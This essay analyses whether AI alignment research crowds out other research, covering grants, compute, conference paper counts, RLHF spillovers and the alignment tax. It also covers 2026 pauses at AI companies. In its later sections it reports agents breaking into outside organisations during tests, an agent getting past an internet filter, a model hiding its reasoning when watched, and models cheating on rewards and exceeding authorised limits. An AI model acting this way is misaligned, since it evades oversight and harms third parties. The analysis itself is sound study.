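Agents are cheap enough that a company might run a great many. At $22 an hour, a thousand agents working all year would cost about $190 million, over a quarter of what Anthropic's safety compute now seems to cost in a year. Studying bigger models, or behaviours that appear only during days of work, would cost more. Alignment research would then need fewer people and more compute for each experiment, and would compete more directly with capability research and customers for chips. MATS now budgets more for compute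 than for its fellows' stipends. In summer 2026 each fellow had $12,000 for compute and a $15,000 stipend, but the autumn programme offered $8,000 a month for compute and $5,000 a month to live on.

People are still needed wherever a test can't tell good work from bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that tests can't do this for important parts of alignment research, and that agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. A company might then believe a dangerous model was safe. Wen and colleagues expect the main shortage to shift from people who propose and run experiments to people who can design good tests. Capability teams also need good tests, so alignment teams could end up competing with them for a smaller group of more experienced researchers.

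## Other research that depends on the same grants and conferences

Outside AI companies, most researchers need grants to fund their work and conferences or journals to publish it. An agency that funds an alignment project may have to turn down a project on medical imaging. A charity that funds alignment may give less to its other causes, and a conference that accepts more alignment papers may have room for fewer on other subjects. Researchers who study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, have the most reason to worry, because they may apply to the same funders and submit to the same conferences as alignment researchers.

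### What economists have found about public research money

Economists have studied since the 1950s whether public money for research adds to what companies spend or replaces it. David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 33 sets of results in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* In 11 of them, public money replaced private money on balance.

Their model of a company's choices shows how either result can happen. The company ranks its possible projects by expected return and pays for them in order until the next one would earn less than the money costs. Suppose money costs 10% a year and the company has three possible $1 million projects, with expected returns of 20%, 12% and 8%. It pays for the first two. The government then gives it $1 million.

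| What the grant pays for | Company's own spending | Total research | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12% project | falls from $2 million to $1 million | $2 million | 1 |
| The 8% project | stays at $2 million | $3 million | 0 |
| A laboratory that raises the third project's return from 8% to 11% | rises to $3 million | $4 million | −1 |

Officials who want more research should avoid funding projects that companies would have paid for anyway. But David and colleagues point out that agencies under pressure to show successes may choose these projects because they have high expected profits. If a company has more profitable projects than it can raise money for, however, and the government pays for one of them, the company spends its own money on the next, and total research still rises by the full grant.

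The estimates in the review vary widely. One study of American industries found that an extra dollar of federal research money displaced eight cents of private research. Another, using national figures for 1949 to 1981, found that a dollar of government contract research brought in an extra 27 cents of private research. A third put the private increase at between 7 and 74 cents.

Economists disagree partly because they study different levels of the economy. Public money was found to replace private money in 9 of 19 studies of companies or their divisions, but in only 2 of 14 studies of whole industries or countries. David and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the more favorable industry results. A promising technology attracts both government and company money, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. Public money can also push up researchers' pay, as Goolsbee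 found, in which case companies spend more without doing more research.

The review gives no overall verdict, because the programmes differed too much and almost none was set up as an experiment. This seems right. A count of 11 out of 33 doesn't mean that a new grant programme has a one-in-three chance of displacing private research.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), the study of defence research that found the opposite of Goolsbee's result, has a better design than most of those in the review. Governments don't hand out research money at random. A government may support an industry because its companies are struggling or are about to invest heavily anyway. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defence budgets, which mostly follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. After the September 11 attacks, for example, American defence research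 grew by a third between 2001 and 2004. Aerospace companies always get a large part of this money and textile companies get very little, so a bigger defence budget gives aerospace much more research money even if its commercial prospects haven't changed.

The study multiplied each country's defence research budget in each year by a fixed share for each industry. It then measured how private research responded to the part of government funding that this figure predicted. The data covered 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and a separate analysis covered French companies from 1980 to 2015.

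The preferred estimate from the industry data is that 10% more government-funded research led to about 5.2% more privately funded research a year later, a little above the 4.3% that the National Interest quoted. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. For American aerospace in 2002, the central estimate implies that $3.03 billion of defence research brought in $1.95 billion of private research, a displacement rate of −0.64.

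Moretti and colleagues also report on whether governments paid for defence research by cutting other research, which is closer to the complaint about alignment. When the predicted defence money for an industry rose by 10%, total government funding for research in that industry rose by 0.9% to 1%. Cuts elsewhere didn't cancel out the increase, but they may have offset part of it. In the United States, defence made up 57% of government-funded research, so a 10% rise with no cuts elsewhere would have raised the total by 5.7%, far more than the estimate. However, defence had a smaller share in every other country in the data, and errors in measuring defence money would also lower the estimate.

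These findings are only weak evidence about alignment grants, because most of them concern government money paid to companies, whereas many alignment grants go to universities and non-profit groups. A study of medical research in the 1999 review is more relevant. It found that public basic research, done mostly outside companies, led drug companies to spend more on their own research, but only after six to eight years. If alignment grants work the same way, it is too early to see their effect on companies.

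Crowding in could also cause some of the displacement that critics dislike. If a university group develops a useful way to check AI systems for deception, an AI company may start a team to build on it, and that team will need chips that capability researchers could have used. An economist who looked only at private alignment spending would record a negative displacement rate and miss the positive displacement of capability research at the company.

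The findings also do not show how much funding one research field loses when an agency gives more to another. The loss depends on how the agency sets its budget.

### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The institute's *Our priority research areas* says the project funds research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try to.

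The programme had more than £27 million by February 2026, when it awarded its first grants to about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If all the money went to those projects, the average grant was about £450,000. For comparison, the institute says its own budget, which pays for its staff and much besides grants, is £66 million a year.

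OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, so at most about £21 million was public money. The public share was probably much smaller, because Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charities and investment funds backed the programme too. The department didn't publish their contributions. An Australian government institute also backed it, so some of the public money may not be British.

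The department also didn't say which budget the British money came from, and neither did Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, which reported the same figures. The source matters because two of the backers, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, are public bodies that fund other science. UKRI is the main public funder of research at British universities. If it took its contribution from a fixed AI research budget, other AI projects missed out on that money. If the Treasury gave the department extra money for the Alignment Project, other AI researchers lost nothing, although the Treasury had less to spend elsewhere. There seems to be no public record of an AI project losing its grant to the Alignment Project, but a rejected applicant would rarely know why the money ran out.

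Alignment funding probably draws some of its researchers from other sciences. The AI Security Institute wants people from many fields to apply, and it sorts its research questions by discipline to help them find ones they could work on. Its advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, and Marcelo Mattar, who studies psychology and neural science. A mathematician who spends two years on an alignment grant may publish less mathematics in that time, but no other AI project loses a researcher.

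It's also unclear whether the company contributions were new money for alignment. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology called OpenAI's £5.6 million "additional", meaning that it added to the fund, but not necessarily to what OpenAI spends on alignment. OpenAI's vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said the contribution "complements our internal alignment work". If the company cut its internal alignment budget by the same amount, the money moved from its own alignment researchers to outside ones. If it didn't, the money might have come from capability research, profits or new investors.

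£5.6 million, or roughly $7.5 million at about $1.35 to the pound, is a small amount for a leading AI company. Anthropic's safety teams seem to use that much in computing power in four days. A company could provide the money without cancelling anything that outsiders would notice.

### Compared with other public funding for AI research

In the United States, alignment grants can reasonably be compared with total federal grants related to AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the Stanford research institute HAI, counts $5.05 billion in such grants in 2024. The National Science Foundation gave about 38% of this, or $1.9 billion.

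The foundation's programme for AI safety research, described earlier, used about $7.5 million of public money a year, or about 0.4% of the foundation's AI grants and 0.15% of the federal total. The average federal AI grant between 2013 and 2024 was about $710,000, so if all the safety money had come out of other AI research, it would have displaced about 11 average grants a year. But the federal total was also growing quickly over that period. It rose by about $1 billion between 2023 and 2024, nearly 140 times the yearly cost of the safety programme.

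Without the programme, Open Philanthropy would probably still have spent its $5 million contribution on AI safety, but the money would not have gone through the foundation.

The $5.05 billion total probably overstates funding for research on AI itself. The Department of Health and Human Services gave the largest part, nearly 42%, and much of that presumably paid for using AI in medicine. The National Science Foundation might also fund alignment outside its safety programme, since a professor can study it with an ordinary computer science grant. Even if the foundation spent ten times as much on alignment as the programme does, that would be only about 4% of its AI grants. The figures end in 2024, though, and safety grants would be more likely to displace other work if the foundation's budget were shrinking.

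Alignment's share of public AI research funding is harder to work out for Britain. Stanford HAI puts British public spending on AI at $454 million in 2024, but this covers contracts and leaves out research grants, for which it had no consistent European data. Many of the contracts are for AI systems that public bodies buy, and some amounts are upper limits rather than actual spending. The Alignment Project's funding equals about 8% of this total, but that percentage doesn't measure its share of research funding.

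A rough calculation suggests that alignment's share of AI research grants could still be much larger in Britain than in the United States. If British AI research grants were a tenth of the American total, they would total about $505 million a year. The largest possible public contribution to the Alignment Project, about $29 million, would be nearly 6% of that if the government spent it in one year, or about 3% a year if it spread the money over two. British researchers in other parts of AI therefore have more reason than Americans to ask where the money came from.

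### Coefficient Giving's other causes

Charities can also displace other work, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most important case because it is so large. A cause can get a smaller share of a charity's money without getting less money. For example, if a charity that gave $100 million to health and nothing to AI now gives $120 million to health and $80 million to AI, health's share drops from 100% to 60%, but health gets $20 million more.

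By the 2023 tally, AI safety had received about $310 million from Open Philanthropy, or 12% of the total, and all other causes had received $2.3 billion. AI safety's share has probably risen since then. If it received $70 million to $300 million in fiscal 2025, as estimated earlier, other causes received roughly $300 million to $530 million.

At least one large group of charities did receive much less money. Open Philanthropy gave $350 million in 2022 to charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. The following year it said it planned to give them $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025.

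AI safety may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. To absorb the whole $250 million, AI safety grants would have had to rise from about $73 million in 2022 to about $320 million a year, slightly more than the top of the range for fiscal 2025. The donors had also become less wealthy, since much of their fortune was in Meta shares, which fell by more than half in 2022. And Open Philanthropy had other global health programmes that could use the money.

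The donors can also change how much they give each year, so AI safety grants don't have to reduce other grants in the same year. If the donors give more to both, they have less left for later. A larger grant for AI safety in 2026 might then displace a grant for malaria nets in 2036, and nobody could detect this by comparing yearly budgets.

Someone who cares most about global health could reasonably object to all of this. But research on algorithmic discrimination probably lost no more funding than capability research did, since neither was among Open Philanthropy's main causes.

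### Research on present harms

The most direct complaints about displacement come from AI ethics. Researchers in this field have documented, for example, facial recognition that makes more mistakes on people with darker skin and a hospital algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Silva and Oduro argue in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety has overshadowed such work.

Silva and Oduro describe how leading AI companies' safety frameworks could affect other research. These frameworks set out which dangers would make a company hold back or restrict a model. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but have no threshold for racial discrimination. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. The frameworks influence which tests people build, and the tests influence which research can win funding and acceptance at conferences. If this is right,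 research on discrimination could lose support even if no funder decided to cut it.

They analysed 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 to see what researchers publish. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and the other three specialise in ethics and society. AI models classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. The table combines reliability with general machine learning, and its percentages are shares of all accepted papers.

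| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) | 2.7 times |
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the number of ethics papers still nearly quadrupled over the period, growing faster than the total number of papers. Silva and Oduro put ethics at between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. In the table, only the share of papers on other topics fell, and that group still gained more than 11,000 papers a year.

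Safety research could grow this much without shrinking other fields because the conferences also grew. They accepted 13,214 more papers in 2025 than in 2020, and safety accounted for about 9% of the increase. If the conferences had kept to 6,946 papers a year and safety had still reached 1,282, other fields would have had about 1,250 fewer papers accepted.

Ethics might still have grown more without safety papers. If each of the 1,282 safety papers displaced another paper, and the other fields lost papers in proportion to their size, ethics would have had about 1,295 papers in 2025 instead of 1,213 without that displacement. If all the displaced papers had been about ethics, the field would have had about 2,500, or 12% of the total. That seems unlikely, because ethics had only 4.6% in 2020, when there was hardly any safety research to compete with.

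Ethics did lose ground at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where its share fell to 4.2% in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. But the number of ethics papers at these conferences still rose, to 836 in 2025, more than twice the 318 at all ten conferences in 2020. Someone attending might well think ethics was in decline, because safety papers had become so much more common.

### Neglect of racial harm

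Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with racial harm, especially to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Across all the safety and ethics papers, the models identified 254 that focus on race. More than half of these appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

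There is good evidence that safety researchers pay little attention to race, but it isn't evidence that they displaced the people who do. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from about 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers. Papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities rose from 7 to 24 over the same period. There was already very little research on racial harm before safety research began to grow rapidly.

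Silva and Oduro give examples of how this neglect can matter. Developers use filters to stop AI systems from producing abusive language, which many people would call a safety measure. Researchers found in several papers that such filters harm racialised users, particularly speakers of African American English. They published this work as ethics research. If safety researchers seldom read it, they may keep building filters with the same fault.

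Some of the result follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the models to count most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so a paper on racial bias would usually be labeled ethics. They acknowledge this and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the label. Where the race-focused papers appeared and what vocabulary they used for the harm clearly don't depend on it. The third measure, how often safety papers mention race, is less independent than they suggest, because the rule has already put many of the papers that would mention race under ethics.

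Research directly about existential risk seems to take up very little space on the main conference programmes. Almost three quarters of the safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, or training models to behave well. Only 28 deal mainly with controlling AI systems that may resist, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Such work may be more common in workshops, company reports and papers outside conferences, which the count leaves out.

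### How far to trust the paper counts

Classifying nearly 70,000 papers by hand would take years, so using AI models is sensible, but it introduces errors that are hard to spot. The models classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so a paper that discusses discrimination only in its main text wouldn't count as mentioning it.

Silva and Oduro repeated the work on a sample with a second AI model. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as ethics or safety. They agreed less well on the next step, which was to confirm that ethics or safety was a main goal of the paper. Here they gave the same answer 85% of the time, but most papers pass this step, so two models could agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

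κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published κ for this step is 0.46, which implies that about 72% agreement would be expected by chance. The models therefore achieved 13 of the 28 percentage points available above chance, a moderate result.

One of the two researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original model in 96 of 131 cases. This check doesn't catch papers that both models got wrong. Models trained on similar text could easily misinterpret "safety" in the same way.

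Errors of this size are unlikely to overturn the main finding about displacement. The number of ethics papers could have fallen only if the models missed most of the ethics papers from 2020, or if most of the papers they labeled as ethics in 2025 were about something else. The rise in the ethics share from 4.6% to 6.0% is less certain, since a modest change in how the models classified borderline papers could remove it.

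The definition of safety matters more than the errors. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) used a broader definition than Silva and Oduro, one that includes making models robust and explaining their decisions. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's models classified only 27% as safety and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. The two projects agreed on 81% of ethics papers. The broader definition would add safety papers, probably more of them in the early years, so the field's growth would look less dramatic.

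Some of the growth may also come from relabelling. A researcher trying to stop a chatbot from insulting people might have called the problem toxicity in 2020 and safety in 2025. The chatbots are also new, so researchers could not have published much about attacks on them earlier.

Paper counts also don't measure funding. A field could publish four times as many papers with the same grant funding if its papers became cheaper to produce, or if companies paid for more of them. A direct test would be to sort grants by subject, as Silva and Oduro sorted papers, and then check whether ethics grants fell at the agencies and foundations that increased their safety grants.

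### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

Critics also suspect that dramatic stories about AI killing everyone make people care less about biased hiring software or false information. If voters stopped caring, governments might eventually stop paying for research on these problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. All of them then said how worried they were about different risks.

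The headlines about catastrophe made ordinary readers more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. They were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

The experiments are large and fairly convincing on this narrow point. They are less informative about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards. People can also easily say they are very worried about everything. Asking them to divide $100 among several risks would make them choose, and might give a different result.

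Public concern is also only loosely connected to research funding. Grant officers, foundation boards and company executives make most of the decisions, and the experiments didn't test these people. A minister with time for one AI bill this year, or a foundation with one AI programme, faces a harder trade-off than someone answering a questionnaire. Silva and Oduro's argument is mostly about such decision-makers, so it could be right even though the public is as worried about present harms as before.

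## How alignment work slows or helps capability research

The displacement rate measures the resources that alignment takes from another use. It leaves out what alignment researchers produce with those resources, and capability teams can use some of that work. Mills spoke to people in the industry who think the AI race may be incompatible with safety. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe companies can scale AI safely. If he is right, making AI safer requires slowing its development. But one of the best-known alignment methods made AI models far more useful and probably sped up the industry, though one of the method's inventors now wants the industry to slow down.

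### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This teaches it a great deal, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains it to give the answers that people prefer.

First, the model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them from best to worst. Most people find this easier than writing a perfect answer themselves.

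Developers then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the person chooses A. If the person chooses B instead, training raises B's score and lowers A's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has ranked.

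Finally, developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a check, this would favour odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate, such as flattery. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point:

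net reward = r − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The number β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 2 but has become 20 times as likely as before gets a net reward of about 1.7.

In a classic 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3 and called the tuned models InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% as much compute as training GPT-3.

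The raters judged how well each answer did what the user had asked, so they could prefer the small model even though it had no more knowledge than the large one. Doing what the user asks is alignment by the definition used here, and it is also what customers pay for. Rob Wiblin, introducing Paul Christiano's lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), calls the method a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. Christiano co-invented the method. ChatGPT attracted customers and investors whose money bought more chips, so in this case alignment research probably crowded in capability research. It is less clear how much alignment research contributed, because OpenAI wanted a product that followed instructions and might have found a similar method anyway.

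AI companies still train models on human feedback, but they also have AI models judge answers, and they train agents on tasks that a program can check, such as repairing code until it passes its tests. Christiano argues that this training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A reliable way to prevent the cheating would be an alignment result, and capability teams would want it too, because a coding agent that fakes its tests isn't much use.

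### Other spillovers

The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* says alignment methods have raised capability in many other cases, and gives debate as an example. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. OpenAI researchers tested it in 2018 on pictures of handwritten digits. When the judge could see only six pixels of each picture, debate raised its accuracy from 59% to 89%. But an ordinary program that sees the whole picture gets nearly every digit right, so the result wasn't a better way to read digits.

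The recent evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues had Claude agents work on training a strong model with a weaker teacher. This work could have helped capability research a lot, because capability teams also need ways to train models on tasks where nobody has the right answers. But the agents' success on the test problem didn't clearly carry over to Anthropic's own training system.

Safety work may also help a company to hire. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. If some of them went to work on capabilities, then safety work helped to recruit people who compete with the safety team for chips. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, and thezvi points out that candidates might praise a company's principles in the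 hope of fitting in.

People in AI safety may also give capability researchers new ideas when they discuss how AI might become more capable. *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) argues that some questions are so complicated, with so many possible approaches, that even experts will have missed useful ideas. It disputes the view, held by some people in AI safety, that capability researchers will already have thought of anything they say. The paper offers no data, but its argument is plausible. AutoGPT, an early program that let GPT-4 work through tasks by itself, is a possible example. Its developers may have got the idea from safety tests described in a document that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Other programmers were already building similar tools, so the tests probably brought the idea forward by a few weeks at most.

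Capability research can also help alignment, for example by producing AI agents that do alignment experiments, but it may speed up further capability research sooner. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capability research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research, mainly because capability researchers get clearer signals of success and depend more on engineering. The forecast took about a week of thought and comes with a warning to take it lightly. Its reasoning fits the results of the automated studies at Anthropic, where the agents did best when a program could score their work.

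### The alignment tax

Aligning a system can also lower its performance or take extra time or money, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of this loss by mixing some of the original training text into the final stage of training.

More recently, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing. If that applied to everything the company ran, and it had no spare chips, the same chips could do about 17% less other work, since 1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83. This overhead is for safety in general rather than for alignment.

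Anthropic's recent delay is closer to an alignment tax in the strict sense. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to tighten security and align the model better. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

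The delay probably sets progress back by less than six weeks. Research compute at Anthropic grew almost fivefold in a year, or about 20% every six weeks, so a run that starts late may have more chips and could make up some of the time. The 14-day wait slows research even less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If Anthropic trained four frontier models in a year, its capability researchers would spend eight weeks of that year using the previous model instead of the newest one.

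The blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company's products kept arriving on schedule. The objection is fair, but the blog acknowledges that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its S-1, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's capability gains relative to its competitors'. Amodei has described a larger effect from an earlier delay, writing that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

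None of this seems to have made Anthropic slow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, relays two doubts about the finding, that Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version and that its spending on compute grew even faster than its models' abilities. The finding also came before most of the pretraining delay, and Anthropic might have moved faster without its safety work.

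The alignment tax could in principle be much larger. The AI Futures Project describes rules under which companies might agree to use safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute. No company has agreed to this, and the safer algorithms are hypothetical.

### What spillovers do to budget shares

A spillover changes how much capability research loses when alignment takes a unit of compute. Let d be the displacement rate, and let σ be the help that capability research gets from a unit of alignment compute, measured in units of its own compute. Then

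net loss to capability research = d − σ

The AI Futures Project assumed that safety research on 25% of a company's compute would advance capability as much as spending another 5% on capability research, which sets σ at 0.2. With d at 1, a safety team that used 6% of research compute would then reduce capability research by 4.8%. If σ were 1, there would be no loss, and if it were above 1, capability research would gain. σ can also be negative if an alignment team's results oblige capability teams to run extra checks, and the loss is then larger than the safety team's budget suggests.

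Nobody has measured σ for a whole company, and an average would be hard to interpret. If 99 alignment projects do nothing for capability and one helps it a hundred times as much as an equal amount of capability work would, σ averages 1. Someone who looked only at the 99 would see a pure loss for capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have been one of the rare projects that help this much.

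Gan finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed share of compute for safety research before knowing how well that research works, unless the research also advances capability.

### Rules for sorting the work

A budget share for alignment needs a rule for classifying work that also advances capabilities. Classifying research by its effects is difficult because, as *Defining alignment research* argues, great research often connects fields in ways that nobody could have predicted. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern all life. A commenter on *Defining alignment research* would classify work by the researcher's goals instead. That may work among colleagues who trust each other, but it works badly for a regulator because a company can claim any goal it likes.

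Westover and Sheffield (2026) wrote the rules in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* with that problem in mind. They want to use laws or voluntary commitments to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. Their definition therefore has to meet three requirements. Cutting the compute it covers must substantially slow progress. This must hold even if companies change or relabel their work to escape the limit. And reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

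Counting everything an AI company does as a capability activity would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some work, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and outsiders can still use the models. The exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but they would drop these exemptions if it proved too hard to judge which work qualifies. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They care little about work that uses hardly any compute.

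Three hypothetical projects show how this differs from Anthropic's rule, which counts work as capability research if it helps safety and capability equally. Westover and Sheffield don't discuss these projects, so the table applies their general principles. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 11 for projects that help safety.

| Project | Compute | Under Westover and Sheffield's principles | Under Anthropic's rule |
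|---|---|---|---|
| Training a coding agent on human preferences, which helps safety and capability equally | 5 units | Capability | Capability |
| Building a monitor that detects when an agent tries to leave its test environment | 2 units | Narrow safety | Safety |
| Fixing training tasks that reward cheating, which helps safety most but also makes the agent better at its job | 4 units | Probably capability | Probably safety |
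| Reported safety share | | 2% | 6% |

Counting everything that helps safety would give a figure of 11%. The company's chips do the same work whichever counting rule is used. The lower figures are more informative about crowding out, because preference training helps capability research a good deal, while the monitor helps it little or not at all. The strictest rule can still mislead, because it leaves out work that was mostly about safety.

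Dean and Larsen separate capability research from safety research much as Westover and Sheffield do. They count compute as capability research if it improves capability at all, even if it also helps safety, so they would count the cheating project as capability research too. The agreement isn't independent, since Larsen commented on a draft of Westover and Sheffield's proposal.

To catch mislabeled work, Dean and Larsen would have companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. This could work well against large-scale cheating. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability research, the chance that 30 independent draws would miss all of it is

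0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

A reader would still have to recognise a capability project from the company's own description. Dean and Larsen think further checks could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the 4% their example gives to non-capability research.

Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day wait, so it also has to distinguish that work from other research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work qualifies. A team that wanted to use a new model immediately would have a reason to describe its project as safety work.

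### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also stopped capability work outright in 2026. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes progress in making AI safe from "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. The distinction is useful here because a company could spend heavily on alignment without ever pausing development, or pause for a month without employing any alignment researchers.

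In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused the part of its reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) instead says the largest run was paused because the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had turned out to be extremely good at hacking. Both the break-in and the new model's hacking ability could have contributed.

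The pause gave OpenAI time to tighten security and run more tests, but the tests were largely inconclusive. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company they couldn't say whether it was safe.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter restricting its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer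 in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI did not say how long the pause would last, only that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a model has no fixed end either, but it slows research less than a pause in training does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that holding back a release doesn't slow capability growth, because the company can keep building. It does reduce revenue, which may mean fewer chips later.

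Anthropic paused training for several weeks in the higher-risk simulated environments where its models practise tasks, though other training could continue. It announced the pause on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, along with a halt to outside tests of its models' hacking skills. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

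These were safety decisions that didn't result from the size of anyone's alignment budget, but they can slow capability research as much as a budget does. A 6% share of a year's research compute equals about 22 days of research, so a company that stopped all its research for three weeks would lose nearly the same amount. Less research was lost per day in the actual pauses than this comparison implies, because they covered only some work and the company could use many of the idle chips for something else.

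### Whether earlier alignment work could have prevented them

Nobody has shown that more alignment research would have avoided any of these stoppages, and whether it could have depends first on what went wrong. thezvi, in *AI #178*, says that OpenAI presented the July incidents mainly as a failure of infrastructure and supervision, but argues that the deeper problem was misalignment. In his account, the agents tried to complete the task by doing things they could tell their developers didn't want. If that is right, better alignment could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's account implies instead that the company needed better containment for its tests, which is a job for security engineers.

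The case for alignment is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra, since staying within its authority is close to what it means for a system to be aligned. The case is weaker for the September incident, where a better filter alone might have stopped the agent, regardless of its goal.

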